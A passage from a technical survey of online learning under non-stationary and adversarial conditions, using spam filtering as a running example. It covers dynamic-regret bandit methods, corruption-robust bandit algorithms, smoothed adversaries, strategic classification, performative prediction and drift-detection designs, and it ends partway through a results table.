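According to Wei and Luo, two papers from 2019, by Auer and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, were the first to achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret in bandit problems without such knowledge. Their algorithms were specific to those problems. Wei and Luo designed MASTER as a general method for adapting almost any learner built for stationary data. It starts copies of the learner at random times and with different lifetimes. In a block of 1,024 rounds, one copy covers the whole block, and typically each quarter gets its own copy with probability 1/2 and each single round with probability 1/32. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest lifetime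 makes the decisions and learns from them while the others pause.

Short copies make large changes visible quickly, and long copies are sensitive to smaller ones. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails:

- A copy has earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. Some action must have improved.
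- Average rewards since the block began have fallen clearly short of the optimistic estimates. The actions in use have probably got worse.

The first test detects a change that a settled learner would miss. A filter that has used the "lenient" setting for months gets no feedback about "strict", but a new copy hasn't settled on either setting, so it tries both.

Wei and Luo state that MASTER achieves the smaller of the two best possible rates, √(S·T) and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, without knowing S or V. Their proof contains an error, which Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) traced to the random schedule in *DARLING*. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probability of starting a copy, but continues to use the original probability. Gerogiannis et al. doubt the error has an easy repair. The bound could still be true, but it currently lacks a valid proof.

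MASTER also has a practical problem that doesn't depend on the error. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that neither test can fail in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds because the thresholds are so cautious. For the simplest bandit with two actions, the minimum is 143 billion rounds. MASTER therefore never detects a change within a million rounds. Its regret bound for that many rounds, including constants and logarithms, is at least 1.4 billion, although regret can't exceed one million.

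Simulations with five actions and 100,000 rounds confirmed this. MASTER declared no changes in any of 4,000 runs per setting and did about as well as a learner that restarted at random. A method with a purpose-built change detector declared 8.3 changes on average when there were ten large changes (0.1 to 0.4). It declared only 1.2 on average when the worst action rose to between 0.005 and 0.05 above the best one.

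*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method built around such detectors. The learner regularly tries a small set of actions whether or not they look promising, for example both filter settings once in every 100 days. For each of these actions, the detector splits the record into an earlier and a later part at every possible point and compares the two averages. If any difference is too large to be chance, the learner restarts. The method doesn't require knowing the number or size of the changes, and it outperformed its rivals in nine kinds of bandit problem. Its guarantee for sudden changes holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the learner to collect samples in between. A spammer who starts a new campaign every few days could violate the second condition.

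### Actions that change at different rates

A single limit for the whole environment treats every action as equally changeable. In a paper from November 2026, *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes*, Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg divide the K actions into M known classes. Class m has K_m actions, and their expected rewards change in at most L_m rounds. The difficulty of the problem is then

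D = (L_1 + 1)·K_1 + … + (L_M + 1)·K_M,

and the algorithm's dynamic regret is of order √(M·T·D), apart from logarithms.

Suppose a mail provider can choose among 1,000 sets of blocking rules. Ten target current campaigns and change in value 99 times over a million rounds, while the other 990 never change. A method that applies one limit to all actions has regret of order √(100 · 1,000 · T), or about 316,000. With two classes, D is 100 · 10 + 990 = 1,990, and the corresponding figure is about 63,000.

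The improvement comes from local restarts. When the algorithm detects a change in one class, it discards that class's records and keeps the rest. It also rechecks actions that currently look bad, because one of them may have become the best. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many trials, so the algorithm starts such checks half as often. It checks more often in classes that change more. A second version estimates the rate of change from the restarts so far, so it doesn't need to know the limits L_m.

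Levy and colleagues prove that regret of order √(T·D) is unavoidable. The additional factor √M is also unavoidable in some cases, because the learner must find out which class contains the best action. These results describe how regret grows but are of little use for predicting its size, since the bound for the mail provider, with its explicit constants, is about 119 billion. The main algorithm also cannot be used directly over a million rounds, because its running time grows with the fifth power of T.

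The environment in this model fixes all expected rewards before the first round, as it does in the work of Besbes and colleagues and of Wei and Luo. Their guarantees therefore cover a spammer who plans every change of tactics in advance, however frequent the changes, but not one who watches the filter settle on a rule and then attacks that rule.

### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

Another approach lets the adversary react freely but limits how precisely it can choose its inputs. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, let it choose a new probability distribution in every round, based on everything that has happened so far. The input is then a random draw from this distribution. For a number σ between 0 and 1, the distribution is σ-smooth if every set A of possible inputs satisfies

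probability of A ≤ (share of all possible inputs that lie in A) / σ.

With σ = 1, every input is equally likely. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can make any region up to 100 times as likely as under uniform draws, but it can't put all the probability on a single point. The limit applies only to inputs, so the adversary can choose the labels freely.

The earlier link filter shows why this helps. An unrestricted adversary can force a mistake every time by choosing an email in the gap between the shares of links known to indicate valid email and those known to indicate spam, and after 20 mistakes the gap may still be about one millionth wide. But if σ = 0.01, the probability that an email falls in a gap that narrow is at most 1 in 10,000, so the adversary can't keep hitting ever smaller gaps.

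A more general argument also covers false labels, for which no threshold may be right every time. It compares the learner with the best fixed threshold, so it concerns ordinary regret:

1. Replace the infinitely many thresholds with a grid of two million. Every threshold then gives the same verdicts as a nearby grid point, except on emails in an interval at most 1/2,000,000 wide.
2. Run a standard algorithm such as multiplicative weights on the grid. For N candidates its regret is of order √(T·log N), which is about 3,800 for a million rounds.
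3. Show that no interval of that width contains many emails. Otherwise, the best threshold might do much better than any grid point.

The last step is difficult because an adaptive adversary can use earlier emails to decide where to send later ones. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) points out that the usual proof then fails, because it relies on independent inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by generating k independent uniform draws for each round, constructed so that the adversary's email is almost certainly among them. The chance that the draws miss the adversary's email in any of T rounds is at most T·(1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, it is below 0.2 per cent for a million rounds. Those rounds produce two billion draws, so an interval of width 1/2,000,000 holds about 1,000 of them. Barring such a failure, the interval contains no more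 of the adversary's emails than that, so the grid adds only about 1,000 to the regret.

For other families of rules, the result depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds: given two emails, no threshold blocks the one with fewer links and accepts the other. Haghtalab and colleagues prove regret of order

√(T·d·log(T/(d·σ))) + d·log(T/(d·σ)),

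apart from even slower-growing factors. This answers a question that *Online Learning* had left open. For thresholds, a million rounds and σ = 0.01, the expression is about 4,300. Reducing σ to 0.0001 raises it only to about 4,800, so even slight uncertainty about where inputs land is enough.

The grid has to suit the uniform distribution, which is easy to describe for a number between 0 and 1 but much harder to describe for whole emails. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution*, study a learner that does not know the distribution from which its inputs are randomly drawn. An adaptive adversary chooses the labels. If the distribution can change c times, their practical algorithm has regret of order T^(4/5)·c^(1/5) for families with a finite VC dimension, or about 100,000 for ten changes in a million rounds. A slower method has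 regret of order √(c·T·log T), or about 12,000 in the same case, but it has to consider exponentially many candidates.

### Whether real attackers are smooth

Smoothness is plausible when something outside the attacker's control disturbs each input, such as measurement error in a sensor. It is much less plausible for email, which arrives exactly as the spammer wrote it. A spammer who sends a million copies of one message puts all the probability on a single point, which violates smoothness for every σ above zero if the reference distribution is continuous.

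Such copies needn't hurt the filter, because it can learn their label from the first report. Smoothness rules out a more dangerous attack, in which the prober described earlier tests emails with slightly more or fewer links to narrow down the threshold and then aims just below it.

The link filter also doesn't need smoothness if some threshold is always right and the share of links can take only a limited number of values, as in emails of a fixed length, because its Littlestone dimension is then small. Both arguments help less with filters that have many features. For example, a linear filter with 20,000 word weights and an adjustable cut-off has a VC dimension of 20,001, and even with σ = 0.01, the regret expression is about 583,000 for a million emails, more than half of the largest possible regret.

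Smoothness may still describe genuine mail fairly well, since its senders don't aim at the filter's boundary. The injection model of Goel and colleagues is a better fit for a mixture of genuine mail and spam, because it assumes randomness only for the genuine inputs.

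## Attackers that falsify feedback within a budget

A spammer who files false reports changes the rewards the learner observes but not the true rewards. Exp3 has low ordinary regret on any sequence of rewards, including false ones, but this regret is calculated from the observed rewards. If false reports make the worst set of filtering rules look best, a filter that adopts those rules can have low regret by this measure and still let large amounts of spam through.

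### Clean rewards, observed rewards and the budget

Suppose a filter chooses one of ten sets of rules for each batch of 100 emails. The clean reward r_t(a) is the share of batch t that rule set a would sort correctly. If the filter chooses a_t, it observes

y_t = r_t(a_t) + c_t,

where c_t is the corruption, for example from false reports. The corruption budget C is an upper limit on |c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_T|. A false report on one email shifts the observed reward of its batch by at most 0.01, so a budget of 1,000 allows at least 100,000 false reports. Over a million batches, that is one for every 1,000 emails. The attacker can spread them out or falsify every report on 1,000 batches.

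Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced this kind of budget for bandits in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). In their model, each action's rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an attacker then alters some of them. They mention click fraud, fake reviews and email spam as applications.

Their main results treat the altered rewards as the learner's real gains. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that clean rewards are what matter in applications such as restaurant recommendation, where a website doesn't benefit from pleasing fake reviewers. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, note that the right choice can depend on details such as whether a fake click on an advertisement counts as a benefit. The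 two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, so the choice makes little difference to a bound that already contains a term of order C.

Exp3's regret bound has no term that depends on the attacker's budget C, so it matters a great deal whether regret is measured on the clean or the altered rewards. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are 0 and 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which uses C units of budget on average. The observed rewards in those rounds contain no information about which action is better, so any learner, even one that knows C, loses about 1/2 per round in clean rewards, or C in total. No learner can therefore guarantee regret below the order of C on clean rewards. Exp3 still has low regret on the altered rewards, because neither action does much better than the other.

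### Corruption before and after the action

The damage an attacker can do with a given budget can depend heavily on whether it chooses the corruption before or after the learner acts. An attacker that chooses beforehand may know all past rounds and the probability of each action, but not which action the learner is about to draw, so it has to decide how to alter the reward of every action. An attacker that chooses afterward sees the action and alters only the reward the learner is about to observe.

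The definition of the budget also depends on when the attacker acts. If the attacker alters rewards before the learner chooses an action, the largest alteration to any action's reward in that round counts against the budget, even if the learner doesn't choose that action. If the attacker acts after the choice, only |c_t|, the size of the alteration the learner observes, counts.

Papers use conflicting names for these attackers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls an adversary "weak" if it is oblivious, "medium" if it corrupts before the learner acts, and "strong" if it corrupts afterward. It reserves "corruption" for the medium adversary and "attack" for the strong one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses "weak" for corruption before the action and "strong" for corruption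 after it. A result about "weak corruption" can therefore concern an attacker who adapts to everything the learner has done so far.

Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker decides how to corrupt the feedback before the learner chooses an action. This assumption doesn't fit one of their own examples, a bot that searches for a competitor's advertisement and then doesn't click on it, to make it look unpopular. The bot can see which advertisement the platform chose before it decides whether to click. The false reporters described earlier can also see the learner's action before they report.

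### Confidence intervals widened by C/N

Elimination is a common method for bandits with fixed reward distributions. The learner tries all actions in turn, keeps an average reward for each, and permanently drops any action that is clearly worse than another. It treats an average over N trials as accurate to within about √(log T / N). This method is vulnerable to attack because the learner makes its decisions on little data. Lykouris and colleagues note that an attacker who corrupts on the order of log T early rounds can make the learner drop the best action.

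If the learner knows C, it can allow for the worst the attacker could do:

1. Try every remaining action once and update its average.
2. After N trials of each, set the radius to √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N. The first term covers random variation, except with a total probability of at most δ. The second covers the attack: even if the attacker spends the whole budget on one action, the sum of its N observed rewards changes by at most C, and their average by at most C/N.
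3. Drop every action whose average is more than two radii below the highest average.
4. Repeat with the actions that remain.

Except with probability δ, the best action always survives this test. Its average is at most one radius too low and any other action's average is at most one radius too high, so its average can't be more than two radii below another's. The timing of the attack doesn't matter, because the limit C/N holds for whichever rounds the attacker chooses.

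The protection requires more trials. An action whose true reward is Δ below the best is certain to go once the radius is at most Δ/4. For ten actions, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and C = 1,000, this gives:

| | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of each action with C = 0 | 7,900 | 31,700 |
| Trials of each action with C = 1,000 | 37,200 | 94,800 |
| Additional regret per bad action | 5,800 | 6,300 |

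Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of additional trials, but each of them costs half as much, so the additional regret hardly changes. Lykouris and colleagues first stated a bound in which each bad action adds C/Δ, and remarked that the gap could be removed. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order

(log T)/Δ_2 + … + (log T)/Δ_K + K·C,

where Δ_2 to Δ_K are the gaps of the bad actions. A version that stops eliminating at a certain point has regret of order √(K·T·log T) + K·C whatever the gaps are. With K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, √(K·T) is about 3,200 and K·C is 10,000.

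The term K·C is unavoidable if the attacker acts after seeing the learner's action. Wang and colleagues consider K possible situations, in each of which a different action gives a reward of ε and all the others give nothing. Whenever the learner tries the good action, the attacker changes the observed reward to zero, which uses ε of its budget C. With K = 10, ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the attacker can do this for 10,000 trials. After 50,000 rounds, the learner must have tried at least five of the ten actions no more than 10,000 times each. If the good action is one of these, the learner has seen only zeros and has missed at least 4,000 in reward.

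An attacker who acts before the learner chooses an action would have to falsify the good action's reward in every round, because the learner might choose it in any of them. The budget would then run out after 10,000 rounds, and the learner can lose at most 1,000 in that time. When the attacker's budget C is known, the unavoidable loss is of order C if the attacker acts before the learner chooses and K·C if the attacker acts afterward.

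### Why seeing the action defeats randomisation

Widened intervals require the learner to know C and to run the additional trials even if nobody attacks. If the attacker corrupts the feedback before the learner acts, the learner can avoid both requirements by choosing its actions at random.

Suppose the learner chooses a certain action with probability 1 per cent in each of 10,000 rounds, so it tries the action about 100 times. An attacker with a budget of 100 can lower the action's reward by 1 in each of 100 rounds. If the attacker picks these rounds before the learner draws its actions, the learner tries the action in only one of them on average. The action's average observed reward then falls by about 0.01, which is the budget divided by the number of rounds. If the attacker acts after each draw, it can lower the reward every time the learner tries the action. The average then falls by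 about 1, which is the budget divided by the number of trials.

Lykouris and colleagues use this dilution in an algorithm that runs about log₂ T copies of elimination, or 20 for a million rounds. In each round it picks one copy at random, choosing the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. A copy that runs once in 1,024 rounds encounters only about one unit of a budget of 1,024. Copies that run less often are therefore more reliable, so when one drops an action, all copies that run more often drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know the budget C, but its regret includes a term of K·C/Δ, times logarithmic factors, for each bad action.

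Gupta and colleagues replaced this with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never permanently drops an action. It works in epochs of growing length, and after each one it estimates how far every action is behind the best, using only that epoch's data. In the next epoch, an action with an estimated gap of Δ gets about 1/Δ² trials, times a logarithmic factor, in random order. An action that looks bad because of an attack therefore still gets some trials, and the effect of the false data fades over later epochs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order K·C plus the sum of 1/Δ over the bad actions.

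For K = 10 actions, C = 1,000 and gaps of 0.1, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues is about 900,000 and that of Gupta and colleagues is about 10,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner that doesn't know C can reduce the K·C term to C in general.

Neither guarantee holds against an attacker who sees the learner's action. Wang and colleagues observe that all of these algorithms rely on the attacker having to guess that action. Choosing actions at random gives no protection once the attacker can see which one was chosen.

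### When the budget is unknown

If the attacker acts after the action and the learner doesn't know C, a low regret in normal times becomes a weakness. Consider a filter with two settings and a million rounds, in two possible situations:

- "Strict" earns 0.5 and "lenient" 0.4, and nobody attacks.
- "Strict" earns 0.5 and "lenient" 0.6, but the attacker lowers the observed reward of "lenient" by 0.2 whenever the filter chooses it.

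The filter observes the same rewards in both situations, so it behaves the same way. Suppose its regret in the first is at most 1,000. Each use of "lenient" adds 0.1 to its regret there, so the filter chooses it at most 10,000 times. In the second situation, the attacker therefore uses at most 2,000 units of its budget, twice the filter's normal regret. The filter chooses "strict" at least 990,000 times, so its regret is at least 99,000. Over more rounds, this regret grows by almost 0.1 per round, as long as the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the filter's normal regret.

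Bogunovic and colleagues prove this result in general, with the same factor of 2. If the learner rarely tries the action that looks worse, the attacker has few trials to falsify. An attacker who had to act before the learner chose would have to alter the reward of "lenient" in every round, using a total budget of 200,000.

When normal regret is of order √T, a budget C of order √T can thus cause regret of order T. If a bound has a separate term for the attack, that term must therefore be at least about C². Wang and colleagues achieve this with a version of elimination that works in phases, each twice as long as the last. The learner assumes a budget that starts no higher than √T/K and eventually halves from phase to phase. Once the assumed budget is smaller than the real one, the learner may drop the best action. But by then the phases are so long that the attacker can only make the best action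 lose to one that is nearly as good. The regret is of order √(K·T) + K·C², ignoring logarithmic factors.

For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the bounds compare as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| C | Known: √(K·T) + K·C | Unknown: √(K·T) + K·C² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,262 | 4,162 |
| 100 | 4,162 | 103,162 |
| 300 | 6,162 | 903,162 |
| 1,000 | 13,162 | 10,003,162 |

In the last row, the bound for an unknown budget exceeds T, the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. Another method from Wang and colleagues runs copies of elimination with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which copy to follow. One version has a bound of √(K·C)·T^(2/3), which is about 548,000 for C = 300. This is lower than the phased method's bound at that budget, but for C = 1,000 it also reaches T, which is a million.

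Accepting higher regret in normal times might make a learner more robust. Wang and colleagues show that if normal regret is of order T^α, with α between 1/2 and 1, the additional regret from an attack must grow at least as fast as C^(1/α). With α = 2/3, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, this bound doesn't rule out regret of about 10,000 in normal times plus about 31,600 from the attack. They don't know whether an algorithm can achieve this.

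In an experiment by Bogunovic and colleagues, average regret barely showed these risks. The experiment had 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. Over ten runs, two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, ended with about the same average regret as a robust elimination method that wasn't given the budget. But in their two worst runs, the standard algorithms' regret was still growing steadily at the end, while the robust method's had levelled off.

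A learner may not need to know C if the situations it faces vary enough. Bogunovic and colleagues also study a learner that sees a new description of each action every round and always chooses the action that looks best. If the descriptions vary randomly enough, the learner keeps getting informative data about every feature without trying actions that look bad. Its regret is of order √(d·T) + C·log T, where d is the number of features, ignoring other logarithms and a factor that grows as the variation shrinks. In the example with two settings, by contrast, the filter learned about "lenient" only by choosing it.

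### When the true rewards change too

All of these results assume that clean rewards come from fixed distributions. Di and Gu, in October 2026, let an adaptive adversary change them in every round. Each action has a list of d features, a, and its clean reward in round t is a·θ_t, the sum of the features weighted by a list θ_t. A round has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses θ_t from what happened in earlier rounds, while the learner sets a probability for each action.
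2. The learner draws an action.
3. The adversary sees the action and its clean reward, including random noise, and chooses c_t.
4. The learner observes the sum of the clean reward, the noise and c_t.

The adversary can choose θ_t freely as long as clean rewards stay between −1 and 1, but c_t also lets it create combinations of observed rewards that no θ_t could produce. Suppose one rule set checks links, another checks attachments, and a third does both and earns the sum of their rewards. If the first two earn 0.3 and 0.4, the third earns 0.7. If the attacker lowers the observed reward to 0.2 whenever the filter chooses the third, no θ_t could produce all three observations, because a real change would keep the third reward equal to the sum of the others.

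A change in θ_t and false reports could produce the same observations, but the learner's goal would differ between the two cases. Suppose "lenient" has been earning 0.8 and "strict" 0.5, and the observed reward of "lenient" drops to 0.3. If the drop is drift, the filter should switch to "strict". If the drop comes from false reports, "lenient" still earns 0.8 and the filter should keep it. In this theory, drift differs from corruption because it changes the clean rewards, which alone determine which choice causes regret. The budget C lets the learner limit its losses without working out which reports are false, which is a separate problem in data streams.

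Some papers use "corruption" for a change in the rewards themselves. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) adds the corruption in round t to θ, so it changes each action's loss according to its features. C then limits real change in the losses, much as a variation budget does, except that it sums departures from a fixed θ instead of changes between consecutive rounds. For a finite set of actions, the additional regret grows only like √C. This can't hold for falsified feedback, where regret of order C is unavoidable.

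### Rarely chosen actions

When rewards keep changing, learners usually estimate the reward of every action in each round, including the actions they didn't choose. Exp3 and similar algorithms do this by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If an action earns 0.5 and the learner chooses it with a probability of 1 per cent, its estimate is 50 when chosen and 0 otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.5.

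When a learner has a 1 per cent chance of choosing an action, it divides the feedback from that action by 0.01. An attacker who acts after the choice can wait until the learner chooses this action, and one unit of corruption then shifts the estimate by 100. Ten units can shift the sum of the estimates by 1,000. If the attacker has to act before the choice, one unit shifts the estimate by only 1 on average, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the learner will choose the action in that round.

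Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, limits the damage by giving each action i a radius r_i:

1. The algorithm calculates its estimates so that a corruption of c_t shifts the estimate for action i by at most 3·r_i·|c_t|, whichever action it drew. A false report about a rarely chosen action therefore can't have an unlimited effect on the estimates for similar actions.
2. The radii never decrease. Over all rounds, the attacker can shift the sum of the estimates for action i by at most 3·C·r_i, where r_i is the final radius.
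3. When setting the probabilities, the algorithm adds a bonus to the total for each action. The bonus is r_i times a factor that includes 3C, so it covers the largest possible shift. The factor also contains a term for random error.
4. The algorithm sets the radii and the probabilities together, so that radii grow little for actions it is likely to choose. This limits the regret that the bonuses themselves cause.

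In the example, the radius of a rarely chosen action can still be about 100, so a single false report can shift its estimate a great deal. The bonus is large enough to offset the most that the attacker can lower the best action's estimate. The bonuses add up to order d·log(dT) times the factor in step 3, which produces the dependence on d·C.

### The bound and its assumptions

With high probability, the algorithm's regret on clean rewards is of order

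√(d·T·log K) + d·C,

apart from logarithms. Suppose a filter chooses among 1,000 rule sets described by ten features, with T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000. Ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms, the first term is about 8,300 and the second 10,000. If the filter treated the rule sets as 1,000 unrelated actions, K·C alone would be a million. According to Di and Gu, the best earlier bound for changing rewards had √(d³·T) as its first term, or about 31,600 here.

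The d·C term is unavoidable. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that even with fixed rewards and a known budget, some problems with d unrelated actions force regret of order d·C. For general sets of actions, which may be infinite, the lower bound is d·√T + d·C, and Di and Gu match it up to logarithmic factors. Changing rewards therefore don't increase the order of regret compared with fixed ones. Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core of the algorithm and the main proof strategy.

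The bound is of little use for predicting a real filter's regret. With its explicit constants and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it comes to about 3 million in this example, but regret can't exceed 2 million when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

There is also no efficient algorithm for general sets of actions. Di and Gu replace an infinite set with a fine grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a million rounds, their upper bound on the number of grid points is about 10^63. Even for a finite set, the algorithm must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and Di and Gu leave open how to do this efficiently with a guarantee.

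The bound also covers only ordinary regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed action. A guarantee for dynamic regret would require limits on both real changes and false feedback.

Finally, the operator has to set C in advance. If the attacker's budget is 1,000, setting C to 10,000 raises the d·C term from 10,000 to 100,000. Setting it to 100 makes the bonus too small to cover the attack, so the guarantee no longer applies. An operator could base C on how many false reports an attacker's accounts are likely to file, but that estimate would be too low if the attacker acquired more accounts.

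## Attackers that change their own behaviour to avoid detection

A spammer who can't falsify reports can still change their emails. If many spammers do this in response to the same filter, they cause drift, and the filter's rules influence the direction of the drift.

Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, studied such changes in malware detection. Lecture slides by Baqazi, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, summarise their definition: adversaries design changes "to evade the classifier immediately or to make future evasion easier". The second half is broad enough to include poisoning. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, use a narrower definition that covers only changes to the inputs of a deployed model. This is drift by evasion, and they give it three characteristics:

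- Only the malicious data change.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers probe it before they try to evade it.
- The change is aimed at that classifier, so it counts only if the classifier's performance drops.

The first is a simplification, since legitimate senders also reword emails that a filter blocks, as the charity in the earlier example did.

### How the filter directs the drift

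Suppose valid emails use the recipient's name and contain few links, while spam has no name and many links. If the filter requires both features of valid mail, an attacker can discover this by probing it and then send spam that has both. Retraining then doesn't help, because no rule based on these two features can separate the new spam from valid mail. Kantchelian and colleagues call this attack data nullification, and the operator can recover from it only by finding new features.

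A filter that checks only for the name is easier to beat, but the spammer doesn't learn that links matter, because test emails with the name get through however many links they contain. Some of the new spam will combine a name with many links, which is rare in valid mail, and the operator can notice this and retrain. Sethi and colleagues therefore argue that a filter that uses every informative feature may delay attacks but make them harder to detect and recover from.

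### Best response to a published threshold

A simple model of the attacker assumes that they know the filter's rule and choose the most profitable reply, which economists call a best response. Suppose a filter scores emails from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 60. Before anyone reacts, ten spam emails a day fall within each point between 60 and 100, and six valid emails within each point between 40 and 60. All other valid mail scores lower. A delivered spam email is worth 1 to its sender, and each point by which the sender lowers its score costs 0.05, because rewording takes work and weakens the sales pitch. The spammer maximises

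(1 if delivered, 0 if blocked) − 0.05 · (points lowered).

It pays to lower a score by up to 20 points, and never further than the threshold. The 200 spam emails that originally scored between 60 and 80 therefore arrive with a score of exactly 60, and the other 200 stay as they were. Lower thresholds give these results:

| Published threshold | Valid emails blocked | Spam delivered | Total errors |
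|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| 40 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The best threshold is 40, 20 points lower than the original scores would suggest, but this depends on how much each kind of error matters. If blocking a valid email is twice as bad as delivering spam, the weighted error total is 200 at a threshold of 60 and 240 at 40, so keeping the threshold at 60 is better.

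In 2016, Hardt and co-authors introduced strategic classification, which studies this kind of game in general. The learner publishes a rule, and the people it classifies then change their features at a known cost to get a better result. Legitimate senders can respond too. If they have the same costs as the spammers and value delivery as highly, all 120 valid emails get past a threshold of 40, but the rewording costs their senders on average half the value of a delivery.

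Keeping the threshold secret provides little protection if attackers can probe the filter. A spammer who can adjust an email's score precisely can find the threshold to within a point with about seven test emails, each halving the possible range. Choosing the best threshold is harder for the operator, because it depends on the spammers' costs, which the operator can only estimate.

### When repeated retraining settles

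Many operators retrain on recent data instead of anticipating how attackers will respond. Suppose that each night the operator in this example chooses the whole-number threshold that would have made the fewest errors on that day's mail, and the spammers adjust each morning. On the first day, 200 spam emails score exactly 60. A threshold of 59 would have blocked all of them and only six valid emails, so the operator chooses 59. The spammers then move to 59, the operator moves to 58, and so on.

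When the threshold reaches 47, the filter blocks 78 valid emails a day and lets through 70 disguised spam emails. On that day's data, a threshold of 46 would have blocked 84 valid emails, while a threshold of 60 would have let through the 70 spam emails but blocked no valid ones. The operator therefore returns to 60 and the cycle starts again. The filter makes 174 errors a day on average, compared with 120 for a fixed threshold of 40. Even if the operator chose 40, the spammers would stop disguising their emails, and retraining would move the threshold back to 60 because it would make no errors on the new data.

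Perdomo and co-authors gave a general account of this problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In their account, the data distribution D(θ) depends on the deployed model θ. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. In the threshold example, no threshold is stable.

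Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε · β / γ < 1,

where ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining therefore settles if attackers respond weakly enough. Each round reduces the distance from the stable model at least by the factor ε·β/γ. The threshold example doesn't meet the condition, because a small change in the threshold can make an email's score jump by 20 points.

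A stable model need not be optimal. Suppose a filter blocks a share θ of suspicious mail, and spammers send it z = 100 − 80θ emails an hour, taking the rest of their business to other providers. The operator's loss is

z · (1 − θ) + 50θ²,

where the first term counts delivered spam and the second represents the harm from blocked valid mail. An operator who retrains takes the current z as given and chooses θ = z/100. Starting from no filter, θ goes from 0 to 1, then to 0.2, 0.84 and 0.33, and eventually settles at about 0.56. Here ε is 80, β is 1 and γ is 100, so the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time.

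At the stable value of 0.56, the loss is 40.1, whereas θ = 0.69 would reduce it to 37.7. A stricter filter would deter more spam, but retraining doesn't account for this because the operator's data don't include the emails that spammers would have sent to a more lenient filter. If spammers responded more strongly, with z = max(0, 100 − 120θ), the operator would alternate forever between blocking all suspicious mail and blocking none.

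These results assume that the data depend only on the current model. A spammer who combines what they have learned from several versions of the filter violates this assumption.

### Keeping some features out of the filter

Sethi and Kantardzic designed a system that accepts that attackers will beat the filter and tries to make this visible. It uses some informative features only to monitor the filter:

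1. Rank all features by how well they separate malicious from legitimate data, and deal them out in turn into two sets.
2. Train a prediction model on one set and a detection model on the other. The prediction model makes all the decisions that users see.
3. For each input, record whether the two models disagree, and keep a running average that gives more weight to recent inputs.
4. Raise an alarm if this average differs from its normal level by more than three standard deviations.
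5. Have experts label a further batch of inputs. If accuracy has clearly dropped, retrain both models.

An attacker who probes the system learns only how the prediction model decides. The attacker may know, for example, that the system records the number of links, but can't find out by testing that links help to identify spam. An attack that fools the prediction model will therefore often fail to fool the detection model, and the two models will disagree more.

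The alarm sounds sooner when the attack makes up more of the mail. Suppose the models normally disagree on 4 per cent of emails, the standard deviation is 1 point, and each new email has a weight of 1/500 in the running average. The alarm then sounds when the average passes 7 per cent. If half of all mail belongs to the attack and the models disagree on all of it, the alarm sounds after about 33 emails. If the attack makes up 5 per cent of the mail, it sounds after about 490. At 2 per cent, the average rises only to about 5.9 per cent, so a spammer can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

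Sethi and Kantardzic tested the design on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of humans and bots, phishing websites and handwritten digits. They had to simulate the attacks because recorded data doesn't change in response to a new classifier. The simulated attacker mixed probes with ordinary malicious inputs, discarded those that seemed close to the decision boundary and generated the attack from the rest. The first test included one attack in a stream of 20,000 inputs, while the second included five in 100,000 inputs, with the attacker probing the updated model each time.

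The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Accuracy, one attack | Inputs labelled | Accuracy, five attacks | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 72.3 | 0 | 53.4 | 0 |
| Label everything immediately | 95.7 | 100 | 95.8 | 100 |
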